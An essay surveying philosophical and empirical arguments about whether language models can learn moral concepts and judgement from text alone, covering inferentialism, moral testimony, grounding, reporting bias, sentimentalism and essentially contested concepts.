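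Suppose two hospital porters work the same shifts and the hospital pays one of them half as much. This supports calling the arrangement unfair. If it is, the worse-paid porter has a legitimate complaint, and the hospital owes him an explanation and perhaps some money. The charge of unfairness weakens if he turns out to be an apprentice on a published training rate, but not if the hospital only calls him an apprentice to save money. On an inferential-role account, someone who can keep making these inferences correctly as the facts change understands "unfair", and there is no further inner grasp of the word to have.

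Text contains many reasons for and against moral verdicts, marked by words such as "because", "so", "unless" and "even though". The sentence "It was unfair, even though she signed the contract, because nobody had translated it for her" gives a reason for the verdict and a reason against it, and shows which one the writer thought weightier. Sellars called inferences of this kind material inferences, which are good because of what the words mean and not because of their logical form. No rule of logic leads from "half the pay for the same work" to "unfair". If understanding a concept consists of mastering material inferences, a learner could understand fairness without a short definition of it, so the failure to find one matters less.

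The theory also helps with thick concepts. Brandom takes from Michael Dummett the example of "Boche", a First World War insult for Germans. Speakers who accepted the word could apply it to any German and would then infer that the person was cruel. People today can know both rules and still refuse to use the word, because they reject the inference from being German to being cruel. Similarly, a learner might master the inferences from descriptions to "cruel" and from "cruel" to condemnation without condemning anybody. This makes it more plausible that a language model could understand moral words, but it also means that understanding them would not give the model any moral commitments.

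Both philosophers, however, thought that meaning involves more than moves between sentences. Sellars included moves into language, as when a child sees two unequal slices of cake and says "unfair", and moves out of it, as when she concludes that she ought to share and then does. A model trained on text encounters only descriptions of these moves. Brandom thinks that someone who asserts something commits herself to it and must be ready to defend it, and it is unclear whether a program that predicts words commits itself to anything.

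The defender of text therefore has to go further than Sellars and Brandom did, and say that for some words the moves within language account for nearly all of the meaning. This is more plausible for "unfair" than for "red". To tell that a payslip is unfair, a person has to know about the contract, the other porter and what the hospital promised, not just look at the payslip. People mostly learn such things through words.

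Pock and colleagues go further in an argument they presented in 2023 at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. On their theory, one experience (the sign) picks out another (the object) by means of a concept, and a concept consists of its links to other things. Fairness, for example, is what it is partly because it means impartiality and partly because people measure behaviour by it. They describe a child who picks up norms from the people around her, comes to think that effort deserves reward, and gradually associates these ideas with the word "fairness". When she says "That's unfair!", she invokes all of them. Other people then learn from what she says and writes, including her misconceptions.

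Fairness in this sense belongs to a society rather than to any one person, and the paper argues that the body of all text is at least a very good model of the society's concepts. A language model that approximates the text would then have the concepts too. The paper even calls disembodiment "almost required" for a machine meant to understand the whole of society, because each person's physical experience is particular while the concept of fairness is shared. This seems too strong, since the child in the paper's own example has a body and still learns what fairness is.

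In the poster's example, such a model is asked whether gay marriage is morally acceptable. It can answer as a religious fundamentalist, a libertarian, a hedonist or a radical, and give reasons that fit each view. The authors value this breadth and worry that post-training narrows it. They compare training on approved moral answers to the treatment in *A Clockwork Orange*, in which doctors give a violent young man drugs that make him sick while he watches violent films. Afterwards he cannot bear to see violence, but it is doubtful that he understands what is wrong with it.

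The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that an untreated model understands any better. The poster concedes that language models may not grasp the "content" of morality, only its social structure. Pock and colleagues also acknowledge that written text leaves out much of what people in oral cultures think. They offer a theory of meaning but no experiment, so how much their case supports the view depends on whether one accepts that a concept is nothing more than its links.

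### Judging what one has not lived through

Critics often say that a machine can't judge suffering because it has never suffered. The usual reply is that people constantly judge things they haven't experienced. A thirty-year-old oncologist has probably never had cancer, lost a child or been unable to pay for treatment, yet she advises patients who have. Palliative care doctors advise dying patients without having experienced death themselves. Most people's opinions about the ethics of bombing cities come from books, films and newspapers, and few people think that only those who have been bombed, or have dropped bombs, may hold one. Defenders of the view can therefore make a parity argument, which holds people and machines to the same standard: if reading is good enough for people, it should be good enough for a machine.

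Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". His reason is that a human can take in only so many books and social experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet". He assumes that enough reading can make up for having no social experience, which is the point in dispute. The chatbots he has in mind also learned from human ratings, not from text alone.

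The parity argument works well against the claim that a judge must have had the very experience she is judging, but less well against the claim that she must have had some experience. The oncologist may never have had cancer, but she has been ill, frightened and let down, and she can draw on those experiences when she reads a patient's memoir. Reading can extend a person's experience, but that doesn't show it can replace experience for a model, which has nothing comparable to draw on.

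Philosophers also question how much moral understanding even an experienced person can get from other people's words. They call this the problem of moral testimony. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), a survey of the debate, starts with someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat, asks a friend, and simply adopts the friend's answer. Asking the friend whether animals can suffer would be unremarkable, but many people find it odd to take the moral verdict on trust. Hills calls a verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony". She argues that it can give people moral knowledge, but usually not moral understanding.

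On her account, understanding why something is wrong requires six abilities. Say that a surgeon wrongly amputated a leg after the patient had refused. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the refusal that the operation was wrong;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a patient who refused a blood transfusion;
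5. pick out the refusal as the explanation, if she knows only that the operation was wrong;
6. find the right explanation in the similar case too.

Hills compares this with know-how. Hardly anyone learns to swim from an explanation, and people likewise acquire the six abilities by practising. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposed sexism and could recognise flagrant cases. When the women he knew explained why a subtler remark was sexist, he could sometimes see it, but he was bad at judging new remarks by himself. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word for it. He would then have had many correct verdicts, but would have needed to keep asking for more.

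A language model might be like Peter, with far more testimony than he had but no more ability to judge new cases. But Hills's account also partly supports the text view. Most moral writing gives reasons as well as verdicts, and training is a sort of practice. When a model reads about a refusal and has to predict the verdict, it exercises something like the third ability. When it reads a verdict followed by "because" and has to predict the reason, it exercises something like the fifth. None of the six abilities requires a person to have suffered. Peter had lived among women all his life without learning to recognise how men mistreated them, though he had presumably not been mistreated in that way himself.

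Learning to predict moral explanations does not guarantee that the explanations are right. Hills treats understanding as factive, meaning that nobody can understand why an act is wrong unless it is wrong. The training penalty, however, is calculated the same way for good and bad explanations. A model trained on a segregationist's pamphlet lowers its penalty by better predicting what comes after "because" there too.

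Hills also thinks understanding matters for more than getting the answer right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but Hills says his action lacks moral worth because he is not responding to what makes it right. The six abilities would not give a model's actions moral worth in this sense unless the reasons it could recite were also the reasons for which it acted.

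Philosophers who defend relying on moral testimony, usually called optimists, doubt that it poses a special problem. Paulina Sliwa describes Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake, cannot decide whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit, and phones a friend for advice. According to Hills, Sliwa replies that Sam's ignorance is what disturbs us, and that given his ignorance, there is nothing wrong with asking. If so, examples like Sam's don't show that there is anything bad about relying on moral testimony.

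*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* offers a reply that bears more directly on learning from text. The paper addresses the argument that testimony cannot put anyone in a position to act with moral worth, because an act or judgement has moral worth only if the person understands why the moral claim behind it is true, and testimony cannot be a source of that understanding. It accepts that moral worth requires understanding but argues that testimony can be a source of it. It distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one. A hearer who cooperates uses what she already believes to make sense of the claim and connect it with the reasons for it. Sam would understand why he should save the child if he connected his friend's advice with the facts that drowning kills, that a child's death is terrible and that a suit matters very little beside it. He could then work out for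 himself what to do about a drowning adult or a cheaper suit.

Much then depends on what the hearer contributes. Sam can supply the missing connections because he already knows about death and suits. A model starts training with random numbers and has nothing to contribute, so the first text it is trained on cannot teach it in this way. Later text might, if the earlier text has given the model enough structure to connect new claims to. Defenders of the view think it does, while critics think a child brings something to the first lesson that no amount of reading could supply.

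### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have had their own version of this argument. Many of them worried for years that human values were too complicated to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI, gave the example of someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person asks a genie-like machine to move the mother further from the centre of the building, and it throws her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things that nobody would think to mention.

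Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that language models had made this worry much less serious. He separated three achievements:

- An AI might understand human values, without being willing to tell anyone about them.
- People might have an explicit function that says how good or bad any outcome is. Barnett calls the problem of obtaining one value identification.
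- An AI might care about human values and act to promote them.

He argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving value identification. People could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement that they could read and use, and that was about as reliable as an average person's. Nobody had to write down the complexity of human values, because the model had learned it from human data. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about any of this. He complained that MIRI's researchers had presented both value identification and caring as hard, and said they should become more optimistic now that value identification was looking easier. As evidence he cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

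The MIRI researchers replied that understanding had never been the hard part. Soares had already written that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what it needed to know about value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky answered Barnett that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that the complexity of values matters because the preferences have to contain all of it. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes makes the same point using the example of contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this does not make them want to stop using contraceptives.

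Soares also raised an objection about judgement as well as motivation. He said that answering everyday dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to identify what would still be good if a very powerful system pursued it single-mindedly. Suppose a function learned from text gives the right verdict on 999 of every 1,000 plans. It would be useful to a doctor checking ordinary plans. But a machine that searched millions of plans for the highest score would be quite likely to choose one that the function had wrongly rated as superb. So good judgement about the cases people write about may not be enough for the cases a powerful optimiser would find.

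The two sides were partly arguing about different things, and Barnett said a year later that careless wording had made his post easy to misread. He kept his main idea but restated it as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what a user means and do not pursue the literal instruction to a disastrous extreme. Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their position. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they argue that even an AI with a few humanlike drives would probably not leave people flourishing, because it would have to care about human flourishing specifically.

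The exchange is more encouraging than its tone suggests on the narrower question of whether a machine can learn moral judgement by reading. Both sides accept that an AI can learn what people value from what they have written, though they disagree about almost everything else. GPT-4 is imperfect evidence for this because it learned from human ratings as well as text, but the MIRI side had already expected a sufficiently capable AI to learn what people value.

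A few people think reading could also make an AI care about harm and fairness. Campolo (2021), in *From language to ethics by automated reasoning*, conjectured that an AI with enough knowledge of the world in the form of language could come to act ethically just by reasoning, without feelings, empathy or social drives. For this to work, morality must be at least partly objective, so that a mind quite unlike ours could discover it. He proposed building several AIs that ask themselves whether anything is valuable. If they agreed that reducing suffering is better than maximising it, this would support the conjecture. If they mostly concluded that nothing matters, it would suggest that a mind needs something like empathy or a social life to develop a concept of morality.

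The test is less informative than it sounds. AIs that had all read the same libraries might agree that suffering is bad because they had met that claim many thousands of times. One reader, Jon Garcia, raised a more basic objection. He described language as a narrow channel for passing mental maps from one person to another, and said that people first form these maps through direct contact with their surroundings. Campolo answered that language itself could serve as the surroundings for a machine to map, though he agreed that nobody yet knew how good such a map could be.

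## The view that moral concepts need experience of the world

Jon Garcia objects that language only passes around maps that people first make through direct contact with the world. This is an informal version of a well-known argument against the text view. There are at least three other arguments, and they need separate answers. A robot that had worked for years on a hospital ward would connect the word "bandage" to real bandages and would have had plenty of practice, but it might never have felt sorry for anybody. Whether it could judge a case of neglect depends on what kind of experience moral concepts are supposed to need.

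### An octopus and a dictionary

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

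Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between language and what the speaker wants to communicate. The octopus receives only the language, which they call form, and they conclude that nothing could learn meaning from form alone, even in principle. In a moral version of the example, a crate of food washes up on one island, the man there keeps it all, and the woman on the other island complains to a friend on a third. An octopus on the cable between the woman and her friend could answer "He should have shared it", because it has seen such replies follow such complaints. But it would not know what food is or why anyone would mind going without it.

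The bear example has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas language models are trained on survival guides, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that they were writing about meaning, and that even an octopus that gave perfect advice would not know what a bear was. This reply is consistent, but it makes their argument less relevant to moral judgement, because an octopus that can give perfect advice about bears without knowing what they are might also give perfect verdicts about crates of food.

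In *Language writ large*, a published conversation with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) applies his older argument about dictionaries to language models. He argues that a learner can pick up new words from definitions only after learning to recognise some things by interacting with them through trial and error. Harnad and his co-workers represented dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps define, and calculated that a reader would need to know a minimum of about 1,000 words to learn all the rest from definitions. Many different sets of 1,000 would do. A child learns such a starting set through experience, but a language model has none, so Harnad concludes that definitions cannot ground any of its words, even though it can write definitions that are useful to people.

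Harnad's account answers the objection that nobody can see or touch fairness. A reader can learn abstract words from plainer ones if she learned the plainer ones from experience. But this also means that she needs no experience of unfairness in particular. If Harnad is right, a language model's word "unfair" is no less grounded in experience than its word "Tuesday", and a robot that had learned to handle enough ordinary objects could learn ethics from books. He also accepts that definitions are only approximate, and the attempts to define harm show how much that can matter. Someone who knew all 1,000 words and looked up "unfair" would still not know whether Irene or Daniel should get the kidney.

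The best-known reply comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with a proof by Gödel. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though he knows nothing true about the man beyond his name. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody. Luke's sentence is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

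Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may be more like Luke than like the ants, because its training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy eventually typed "Get me out of here!", most people would take him to mean it. But Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models belong to a linguistic community in the way that Luke and Izzy do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They point out that a small child can have such an intention only implicitly, and they warn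 against holding machines to a higher standard than children.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, this settles little about moral judgement, because reference requires so little. A speaker can refer to Peano while being wrong about him, and Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model could refer to things about which it is totally incompetent. So a model's word "unfair" might refer to unfairness even if the model gave the wrong verdict every time. They also say that their question differs from Bender and Koller's, which is whether a system can learn what words mean.

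It is also doubtful that moral words get their reference the way names do. Externalists often use the example of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there call it "water", but their word refers to a different substance from ours. In the 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a twin planet where the word "wrong" had a different history, so that people on Earth applied it mainly to acts with bad consequences and people on the twin planet applied it mainly to breaches of duty. If "wrong" worked like "water", people from the two planets who argued about euthanasia would merely be talking about different things. But they appear to disagree, which suggests that a word's history does not fix what counts as wrong.

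### Whether "harm" is more like "red" or more like "contract"

Nobody learns everything about "red" by reading. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue, but she cannot pick out the red scarf from a pile. It is hard to say what someone who learned "contract" only by reading would be missing. Someone who knows what counts as an offer and an acceptance, what excuses a breach and what the injured party may claim can use the word as well as a solicitor can, and contracts have no special look to recognise.

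"Unfair" seems close to "contract", since the facts that make the porter's low pay unfair could all be written in a letter. Some harms are similar. If a man's colleague secretly spreads a lie about him, he may lose a promotion without feeling anything, and a reader can still understand how the lie harmed him.

Pain is the difficult case. An oncologist might offer a patient a choice between a treatment that causes three months of severe nausea and one that causes permanent numbness in both hands. Nearly any reader could tell that both are harms, but it would be easier to judge which is worse after being very sick or trying to button a shirt with numb fingers. Most oncologists have experienced neither, so they ask patients. Doctors rely heavily on what patients tell them, even asking them to rate their pain from zero to ten, and many patients have published detailed accounts of both conditions.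 A text-trained model could learn from those accounts how patients usually compare the two. It could not check the comparison against a memory of its own, which might matter if an unfamiliar drug caused a sensation that no patient had yet described.

Whether something harms a person can probably be learned largely from text, as the meaning of "contract" can. Judging how badly it harms them probably depends a little more on experience, as understanding "red" does.

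### What writers leave out

Another argument is that the text itself is incomplete, because people rarely write down what everybody knows. In 2013, the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this problem reporting bias. In one of their examples, a large collection of text mentioned murdering more often than blinking, although people blink thousands of times a day. A learner that took frequency in text for frequency in life would overestimate how common murder is.

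Moral text is likely to be even more lopsided. Newspapers report that a surgeon operated on the wrong leg, but not that a surgeon did not steal from a sleeping patient. Hardly anyone has written that it would be wrong to prop a door open with a baby. A competent person knows this without being told, while a learner from text has to infer it from what people wrote about babies and doors.

Writers also leave moral meaning for readers to infer. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that is asked about its latest romantic interest and replies that it has discovered how much it loves its sister. The reply would be charming in answer to a question about family, and is objectionable here only because of what it implies after a question about romance. Linguists call the study of such meaning pragmatics.

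Guangliang Liu and his co-authors think the main obstacle to moral learning in language models is that situations raising the same moral concern can be worded very differently. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* gives two examples from a dataset: kicking a child out of his own birthday party, and not telling one's mother that one smokes cannabis. The sentences have almost nothing in common, but the dataset labels both "authority", one of the six kinds of concern in moral foundations theory. The others in this psychological theory are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. A model that generalises by similarity of wording would not obviously group the two situations together.

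To see whether more examples would help, Liu and his co-authors trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on between 1,000 and 210,000 labelled examples. They compared a simplified task with two moral labels to classifying film reviews as positive or negative. As the training set grew, accuracy rose towards 100 percent on the reviews, but on the moral labels it barely rose for one dataset and not at all for the other. They conclude that models improve mainly on new situations that resemble ones they have already seen.

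A more mundane explanation is that people disagree about the labels. For example, they might disagree about whether throwing a child out of his own party is disrespectful of authority. Ziems and colleagues, who built one of the two datasets, found that people did worse than trained models at reproducing annotators' labels for all six moral foundations. If the labels are partly arbitrary, more training cannot bring accuracy on new cases close to 100 percent, whatever the model understands. BERT is also a poor guide to what much larger models can do.

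Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, proposed a remedy. They argue that people learn the unspoken links between actions and moral verdicts partly through physical and social experience, which language models lack, so somebody should write the links down. One of their cases is advice to brush your teeth with laundry detergent. Spelled out in the order that they recommend, the reasoning would go roughly like this:

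1. The action is putting detergent in your mouth.
2. The consequence is that you may burn your gums or poison yourself.
3. This goes against care, one of the six moral foundations.
4. The speaker is recommending the action, not warning against it.
5. So the advice is unacceptable.

They used an existing language model to write thousands of these explanations, giving it each case with the correct verdict and prompting it to explain the verdict in steps. They then trained smaller models on the explanations. The cases were short exchanges with a chatbot from the dataset that Ziems and colleagues built, and the possible verdicts were "agree", "disagree" and "neutral".

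With this training, the accuracy of a Llama model with three billion parameters rose from 39.0 to 67.6 percent in one version of the paper. A later version, which revised the steps, gives these results for the same model trained on all 23,500 examples:

| What the model trained on | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Cases and verdicts only | 39.0% |
| Cases, verdicts and ordinary step-by-step explanations | 66.5% |
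| The authors' steps, with the correct moral foundation supplied in the test | 71.0% |
| The authors' steps, with no foundation supplied | 76.6% |

The gain cannot simply be due to the correct answer leaking into the test. The model that wrote the explanations had been told the correct verdict, but the small models saw it only in training and had to produce it themselves in the test. In one set-up they received the correct moral foundation, which came from human annotators. This is a substantial hint, but it does not reveal the verdict, because advice to drink detergent and advice to visit a sick friend both concern care. The last row of the table shows that the model could also do well without the hint.

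These numbers still need careful interpretation. Always giving the most common of three answers would score at least a third, yet Liu and colleagues report that models trained only on cases and verdicts often did worse. This suggests that something was wrong with the ordinary training, which would make any alternative look good. They also report the best of three training runs instead of the average. In the earlier version, supplying the correct foundation raised the model's score from 62.1 to 67.6 percent, but in the later version the model did better without it. Because this result reversed when they revised the steps, it is weak evidence about which steps matter. Adding ordinary explanations accounted for most of the improvement in the table, 27.5 points.

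It is also unclear how far the verdicts measure moral judgement. In Ziems and colleagues' dataset, an annotator wrote a rule that seemed relevant to a chatbot's reply, then recorded whether the reply agreed with it. For a chatbot that claimed to smoke cannabis illegally for its anxiety, they list four possible rules. The reply breaks the rules against using harmful substances and against breaking the law, but it fits the rules that recreational drugs are okay to try and that people should be able to use any treatment that works. The "correct" verdict therefore depends on which rule the annotator had in mind, and the small models never saw the rule. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the 26 percent of examples on which all annotators agreed. Even so, DeepSeek's much larger chat model matched only 46.6 percent of the verdicts when asked directly. The small models may have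 done better partly by learning these annotators' habits.

With those reservations, the remedy partly supports the text view. If learners needed experience of their own, explanations in words should not have helped much. They did help, although the language model that wrote out the unsaid steps and the one that learned from them both lacked first-hand experience of everyday actions. The first model did work from the verdicts of annotators, who had that experience. The experiment is therefore consistent with the idea that experience is needed at some stage, but it suggests that the experience of the people who supply the text could be enough.

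A defender of text can make the same point about reporting bias. Writers leave out the obvious premise but usually keep the conclusion. For example, people rarely write that burns hurt, but they often describe a cook snatching his hand off the stove and swearing. A model may predict the swearing better if it represents the pain. Models should have more trouble learning premises that rarely affect what people write next, and results from Liu and colleagues are compatible with this. Their models did best on cases about care, which made up about 40 percent of the training data, and much worse on cases about sanctity, which were rare.

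### Judgement as a skill

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that young people can become good at geometry but do not seem to acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. He reasons that practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people get to know through experience, and that the young have not had time to gain much experience. He also compares virtues to crafts, saying that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building.

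The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a modern version of this idea. They had studied how people learn to drive and play chess, and in 1990 they argued that ethical skill develops through the same five stages. Their scheme might apply to a doctor learning to give patients bad news as follows:

1. As a novice, she follows a rule that she could apply without knowing the patient, such as always telling the whole truth.
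2. As an advanced beginner, she notices things that the rule does not mention. This man stopped listening after the word "cancer".
3. When she is competent, she notices so much that she has to choose what to aim for, and she lies awake if she chose badly.
4. When she is proficient, she sees immediately what matters to this patient, but still has to work out what to say.
5. As an expert, she usually sees what to say as well, and says it.

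The sleepless nights in the third stage matter because the brothers thought that learners progress through emotional involvement in the outcome. Hubert Dreyfus later cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which those who stayed detached tended not to become experts. This does not prove that detachment held them back, since some nurses may have become detached because they were struggling. The brothers also criticised the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who had treated the ability to justify decisions by universal principles as the highest form of moral development. They thought that experts often cannot state the principles behind what they do, and that people who argue fluently about principles may handle real cases on the ward badly. They would therefore not have regarded language models' fluent essays on medical ethics as evidence of skill.

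However, people learn many practical skills partly by studying cases that others have described. Law students read judgments, chess players replay old games, and junior doctors discuss patients they never met. Such cases can offer better feedback than practice. A doctor in an emergency department may treat thousands of people without learning what happened to most of them a month later, whereas a case report normally includes the outcome. During pretraining, a model that predicts a report wrongly is corrected immediately, and it can go through more cases than any doctor will see in a lifetime.

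People also learn less reliably from living with the outcomes of their actions in ethics than in driving. A driver who takes a bend too fast finds out at once. A surgeon who talks a frightened patient into an operation may get a good result and a grateful patient, and conclude that he handled the conversation well. Many slave owners dealt with the people they owned all their lives and died convinced that slavery was just. Experience corrects moral mistakes only if the learner can recognise them as mistakes, and other people often have to point them out in words.

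Even so, described cases leave out one part of the skill: deciding what to notice. Suppose a report mentions that a patient glanced at her husband before she agreed to an operation. The writer has picked that glance out of hundreds of details and, by mentioning it, signalled that it matters. The doctor in the room had to spot it while also thinking about the blood results. A model trained on reports may become very good at interpreting glances that somebody has written down without learning to find them. This matters less for a chatbot than for a robot, because a chatbot's users also describe their situations in words. But a user who is bullying his wife is unlikely to mention a glance like that, and a good adviser would know to ask about it.

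### Feeling

Sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement depends on feeling, starts from a claim David Hume made about wilful murder in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He claimed that readers who examined such a murder from every side would find motives, passions and thoughts, but would not find the vice until they looked into themselves and noticed their own disapproval.

Jesse Prinz defends a strong modern version in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He thinks that to judge an act wrong is to have a disposition to feel certain emotions about it, such as anger if someone else does it or guilt if one does it oneself. Because a disposition need not be active, a tired magistrate can condemn a burglary without feeling angry. But someone who had no such dispositions could not make moral judgements. She could report what other people condemn, much as the blind woman can report that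 tomatoes are red. If Prinz is right, and if language models feel nothing, a model's verdict that the surgeon acted wrongly is a report about other people's disapproval.

Part of the evidence for sentimentalism came from experiments in which psychologists made people feel disgusted, for example with a bad smell or a dirty desk, and found that they judged unrelated acts more harshly. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the available experiments in 2015, they found a small average effect, which disappeared when they allowed for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Even a reliable effect would show only that feelings can influence moral judgement, not that they are necessary for it.

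Psychopathy looks like a better test, because people with the condition tend to lack guilt and empathy. In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He asked them about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including small children, say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. The psychopaths distinguished between the two much less, which suggested that without normal feelings they had never grasped how moral rules differ from conventions.

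The psychopaths in Blair's study erred by treating talking in class as if it were wrong whatever the teacher said, not by treating hitting as a mere convention. Blair suspected that they were trying to show how much they had reformed. In a 2012 study of 109 prison inmates, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reduced this incentive by telling the inmates how many of the acts on a list people regard as wrong even without a rule against them. The inmates had to pick out those acts, so condemning everything no longer helped. Those with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. Another team, led by Maaike Cima, had already found that psychopaths answered a set of moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

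This finding gives the text view some support, since it suggests that someone can give ordinary moral verdicts with much less concern for others than most people have. It does not show that a learner could do so with no feelings at all. Psychopaths have been in pain, lost their tempers and resented being cheated, and they grew up among people who scolded them. A sentimentalist can also say that the inmates were reporting which acts other people condemn, which is roughly what Aharoni and his colleagues asked them to do.

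In "Moral zombies" (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms resemble philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences, in the ways that matter for morality. She argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing what pain feels like. In her view, values can only be items on a list for a system that feels nothing, perhaps weighted by importance. She concludes that such a system cannot value anything, act for moral reasons or be accountable for what it does.

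Much of this could be true without affecting whether the system's verdicts are right. People quite often judge that something is wrong without being moved by it. A severely depressed nurse may know that she ought to answer a patient's bell, and be able to explain why, but feel nothing and stay in her chair. Her colleagues would have no reason to think she had forgotten what neglect is. A hospital has good reasons not to put a moral zombie in charge of a ward, since it would not care about the patients and could not meaningfully be blamed for anything, but these are not reasons to ignore it if it points out that a patient never consented.

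The sentimentalist's best answer is that the nurse learned what neglect is before she became depressed, when it still bothered her. If McDowell is right about cruelty, a learner that had never been bothered by anything might fail to recognise a new form of cruelty, such as a kind of online humiliation that nobody had yet condemned in writing.

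## The view that there is no single judgement to learn

Some people think a machine cannot learn the right judgement about certain moral cases, from text or from anything else, because competent people do not share one. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks her doctor for advice about sex and begs him not to tell her parents. One doctor would keep the secret, and another would tell her parents because he thought she was in danger. Both have read the textbooks and felt sorry for frightened patients, so it seems unlikely that either needs more reading or experience to understand the other's view.

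The modest form of this view is that human writing contains several rival judgements about what is harmful or fair, and that a machine cannot choose between them just by learning what people have written. The ambitious form is that nothing makes any of them correct. The modest form is easier to test, and it is enough to challenge the idea that moral judgement can be learned from text alone.

### Gallie's champions

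The idea owes most to *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956), which describes an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, the season never ends, and "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each has supporters who call it the champions. The supporters know that other people disagree, so they point to a fine piece of bowling, or argue that the game was always about speed. They may persuade someone who is undecided, but no rule could settle the matter for everybody, because they are partly arguing about what counts as playing well.

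Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life were all concepts of this kind. He called them essentially contested, and gave seven conditions:

1. The concept credits somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders without contradicting themselves.
4. What counts as achieving it may change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
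5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All the parties accept the authority of an original example, which Gallie called an exemplar.
7. Their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop whatever was good about the exemplar.

He included the exemplar to rule out plain confusion. If two people argue about whether a bank is a good place for a picnic, and only one of them means a riverbank, they should stop arguing. The supporters of rival teams have a real argument because they all admire the same early players but disagree about what made those players good.

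Gallie thought that social justice has two main conceptions. On one, people should get what they have earned. On the other, people who work together should share what they produce, so that everyone who cooperates can live decently. He thought that any morality worth the name contained both, and cited two parables from the Gospels as an example. In one, a master rewards the servants who made a profit with his money. In the other, the owner of a vineyard pays all his labourers the same, however late in the day they started.

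Harm fits Gallie's scheme less well than fairness does, because it is not an achievement and people don't compete to produce the best example of it. Gallie left open whether the central concepts of ethics, such as duty and moral goodness, are contested, and he accepted that everyone agrees on some moral judgements. Even so, doctors who disagree about helping a dying patient end her life may well disagree about whether an early death she wants would harm her.

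He thought that when somebody uses a contested concept properly in one situation, other people still cannot be sure how she will use it in the next, perhaps equally properly. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn such a concept from examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would answer that her uses must follow some pattern. Even if they do, a library contains the verdicts of millions of people, who may be following different patterns.

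Gallie imagined a wavering supporter who watches a rival team, sees more clearly what she had always admired in the early players, and changes sides. The same performance impresses other people without converting them. He concluded that an argument in such disputes can have real force even if it will never persuade everybody, and that some changes of mind are more rational than others.

### Telling children to be fair

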